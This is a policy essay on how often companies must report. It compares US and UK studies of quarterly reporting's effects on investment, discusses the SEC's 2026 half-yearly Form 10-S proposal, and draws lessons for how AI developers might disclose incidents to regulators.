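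Companies file event-driven notices on Form 8-K, generally due within four business days of the event. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) explains that some events, such as bankruptcy, always require a notice. Others require one only if the company decides they are material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider them important.

Under the cybersecurity item, which the SEC added in 2023, the four business days for reporting start when the company decides that an incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but the rule sets no fixed deadline for deciding.

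Suppose hackers enter a company's systems on March 1, 2027. The company discovers this on March 11 and decides on April 8 that the incident is material. The 8-K is due on April 14, 44 days after the break-in. Detection took ten of those days, the company's deliberation took 28, and the filing period took six. Cutting the filing period to two business days would save only two days, while starting it at discovery would save 28. New York's 72-hour deadline for AI developers also leaves room for long deliberation if it runs from a determination.

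### Two natural experiments

The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Some stock exchanges required quarterly reports earlier, so companies had to start reporting more often at different times. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, used these differences in timing to study investment in fixed assets such as factories and machinery. They matched each company that had to report more often with one of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly.

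*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) studies British companies, which from 2007 had to publish two interim statements a year in addition to their half-yearly reports. The UK dropped the requirement in November 2014. To remove the influence of the wider economy, the paper subtracts the change in investment at comparison companies from the change at affected companies.

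| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–1970, with up to five years of data before and after each change | 2005–2010 for the start, 2014–2015 for the end |
| Affected companies | 545 forced to report more often | 2,912 yearly observations of companies forced to start; 45 companies that later stopped |
| Comparison companies | 545 already reporting quarterly | Companies that reported quarterly by choice |
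| Effect on investment | Capital spending fell by 1.9% of total assets | No statistically significant effect |

The American effect is large. Capital spending fell by 1.9 percentage points, about a fifth of the wider sample's average of 8.6 percent of assets, and the effect lasted at least five years.

Kraft and colleagues found that sales growth and productivity fell along with investment, which suggests that managers weren't just cutting wasteful spending. The cuts were concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off, which suggests that managers avoided projects that would make the next few quarterly reports look bad. The result held when the researchers also matched companies on their earlier investment. This check matters because the affected companies had invested more than the others to begin with, so their investment might have been returning to normal.

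In the UK, capital spending by the companies that had to start reporting fell by about 1 percent of assets, but it also fell at those that already reported. Nallareddy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in capital spending, research or intangible assets. They also found no significant effect after the requirement ended, but a modest effect would be easy to miss with 45 companies and one year of data.

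### Why the results may differ

The most convincing explanation is that American companies had to publish financial statements, while British ones only had to describe their position and any important events. Investors can punish a company for a bad profit figure, but a general description gives them much less to react to. Kraft and colleagues make this argument themselves.

Nallareddy and colleagues tried to test it by looking only at companies that published quarterly sales and earnings, and still found no effect. But few of the companies forced to start reporting published those figures. The study's data imply that only about 20 did in 2010, so the test is inconclusive.

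The studies also cover different periods. The British requirement came just before the financial crisis, which cut investment everywhere. Replacing the crisis years with 2011–2013 did not change the result. The American study covers markets of more than fifty years ago, and it is debatable whether its estimate is now too high or too low. Its authors think pressure for short-term results has grown since then, which would make the estimate too low.

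*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes a laboratory experiment whose results fall between the two. Frequent reports made participants modestly more short-sighted and did not stop them from overinvesting.

The benefits of more frequent reporting are also uncertain. Butler, Kraft and Weiss, in *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings*, examined 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973. They found little difference between companies that reported quarterly and those that reported half-yearly in how quickly share prices reflected accounting information. In the UK, analysts' forecasts became somewhat more accurate for companies that had to start reporting, though the evidence is statistically weak.

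### The proposal for half-yearly reports

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies replace their three 10-Qs a year with one half-yearly report, Form 10-S. According to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), the new form would contain the same kinds of information as a 10-Q and have the same 40- or 45-day deadline. A company would choose its schedule once a year and could not change it midyear.

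For a large company whose financial year starts in January, a problem that arose on January 10 would appear in a 10-Q by May 10. On the half-yearly schedule, investors might not read about it until August 9, unless it required an 8-K.

Supporters argue that fewer reports would save money and let managers concentrate on the business. The SEC estimates savings of more than $200 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). That averages about $43,000 for each of the roughly 4,700 companies on American exchanges, though those that switched would save more. Commissioner Mark Uyeda adds that investors can show companies which schedule they prefer, and that companies would still have to file 8-Ks.

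Opponents reply that ordinary investors would fall further behind institutions, because institutions can buy other data. The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* also reports fears of larger price swings between reports and weaker accountability. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, is among the critics and helped fund the British study, whose findings weaken the main argument for the change.

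Reporting less often may save companies less than supporters hope. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting quarterly, because investors expect it and loan agreements often require it. When the UK made interim statements optional, only 9 percent of the companies in the study stopped issuing them. Practitioners told the researchers that stopping saved little because companies already had the internal processes to produce the statements.

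The public response was large, but counts of it differ widely. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 5,000 comments, while *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), published by the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, claims more than 200,000, with 99 percent opposed. Many of the comments were prewritten letters, so they are a poor measure of public opinion.

The change was still a proposal on November 23, 2026. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) reported on that date that final rules on the SEC's more advanced projects were likely in early 2027. Stock exchanges may also have to change their rules, since Nasdaq requires quarterly figures.

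### Whether companies hide or delay bad news

In a 2005 survey cited by Kraft and colleagues, 78 percent of finance chiefs said they would sacrifice some of their company's value to meet a quarterly earnings target. A later study of European companies found signs that quarterly reporting led managers to adjust production and spending to improve their results. Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for the UK and found no such effect. They point out that the database used in the European study fills in missing quarters by dividing up half-yearly or annual figures.

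The best available figures on 8-Ks about AI cover what companies disclose, rather than how promptly. The Social Science Research Council collected 7,856 such filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals and contracts for computing power, and few mentioned safety or risk. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google together filed only 56, or 0.7 percent.

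This pattern would appear if companies announced good news and kept quiet about bad news, but it doesn't prove that they did. The data omit incidents that companies didn't report, and the dates when they discovered the ones they did. Few AI failures may have been costly enough to matter to a company as large as Amazon. The drug reports in the previous section are better evidence of delay because they include both the discovery date and the reporting date.

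### An AI item for Form 8-K

The Social Science Research Council wants an AI version of the cybersecurity rule, a new 8-K item that would require companies to file a notice whenever an AI incident materially affected them. Examples include a model that misprices loans, an error that forces the company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Companies would not have to report a change to a model unless it meaningfully affected the business.

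The annual 10-K would gain a standing section on AI. Each company would describe how it tests and monitors its systems, who is responsible for them, and which outside suppliers it relies on. Companies would label the main facts in a standard, machine-readable format so that analysts could compare them. Until the SEC adopted these rules, it could publish guidance with examples.

One suggestion for that guidance would also be useful to AI regulators. If the rate of harmful outputs or successful jailbreaks rose far above normal, the company would review whether it had to file an 8-K. The threshold would trigger an internal review instead of a notice, so false alarms would not reach the SEC. But outsiders would not know about reviews that ended without a filing, so an AI regulator could ask companies to include the number of such reviews in each periodic report.

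The proposal argues that the depth of a disclosure matters more than its frequency. The British experience supports the claim that depth matters. Before interim statements became mandatory, 52 percent of the companies that already reported quarterly by choice gave both sales and earnings. By 2010 only 19 percent did. The regulator had required a report but no figures, and many companies apparently took this as permission to say less. California's quarterly summaries, which have no required metrics, could lose detail in the same way.

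The second half is less convincing. A detailed annual section could describe a safety filter accurately in February and be wrong by May because the company had switched the filter off. An 8-K would correct it only if the company noticed the change and considered it material. Otherwise investors would have to wait for the next annual report to learn of it. The council may also have a conflict of interest. It discloses in its article that Tim O'Reilly, who co-leads its work on AI disclosure, is an investor in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which petitioned the SEC to allow half-yearly reports.

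Materiality is also a poor test of danger to other people, because harm to outsiders counts only as far as it affects investors. A company of OpenAI's size could reasonably decide that a break-in like the one at Medicare would not affect its finances. A near miss could still be material if it revealed a real chance of an enormous loss, since courts weigh both an event's probability and its magnitude. Privately held developers would usually have no duty to file.

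### What carries over to AI regulators

The investment cuts that Kraft and colleagues found depend on managers who fear a fall in the share price and investors who can't tell a good long-term project from a bad one. A confidential report to a regulator has no direct effect on the share price, so their estimate is a poor guide to the drawbacks of quarterly safety reports. But a public safety score could create similar pressure, and a developer might choose a quick filter that improves next quarter's score over research that would make its models safer in two years.

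The evidence on preparation costs applies more directly to AI reporting. The SEC's $200 million and the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours a year for AI developers are both forecasts, and the British experience suggests that much of the cost is for systems a company needs anyway. A developer that already tracks its models every hour would save little by reporting every six months. Less frequent reports can also cause bottlenecks. An accountant interviewed by the Los Angeles Times warned that, in the worst case, auditors would have to fit six months of review work into 40 to 45 days. A small AI regulator could have the same problem if every developer filed twice a year on the same dates.

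AI developers could also time their actions around reporting dates, as companies that report to investors do. A developer that reports at the end of each quarter could start using a risky internal model on the first day of the next quarter and not have to disclose it for almost three months. Requiring developers to give notice when they start using such a model would prevent this.

California's law does not say when a large developer may switch from quarterly summaries to another schedule, so a developer that expected a bad quarter could try to move to half-yearly reports just before it. The SEC has proposed barring companies from changing schedule midyear, to avoid confusing investors. A similar rule for AI developers would make such a switch harder to time.

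The SEC takes little risk in letting companies choose how often to report, because investors and lenders will push many of them to keep reporting quarterly. But only the state government reads California's confidential summaries, so nobody else can object if they arrive less often.
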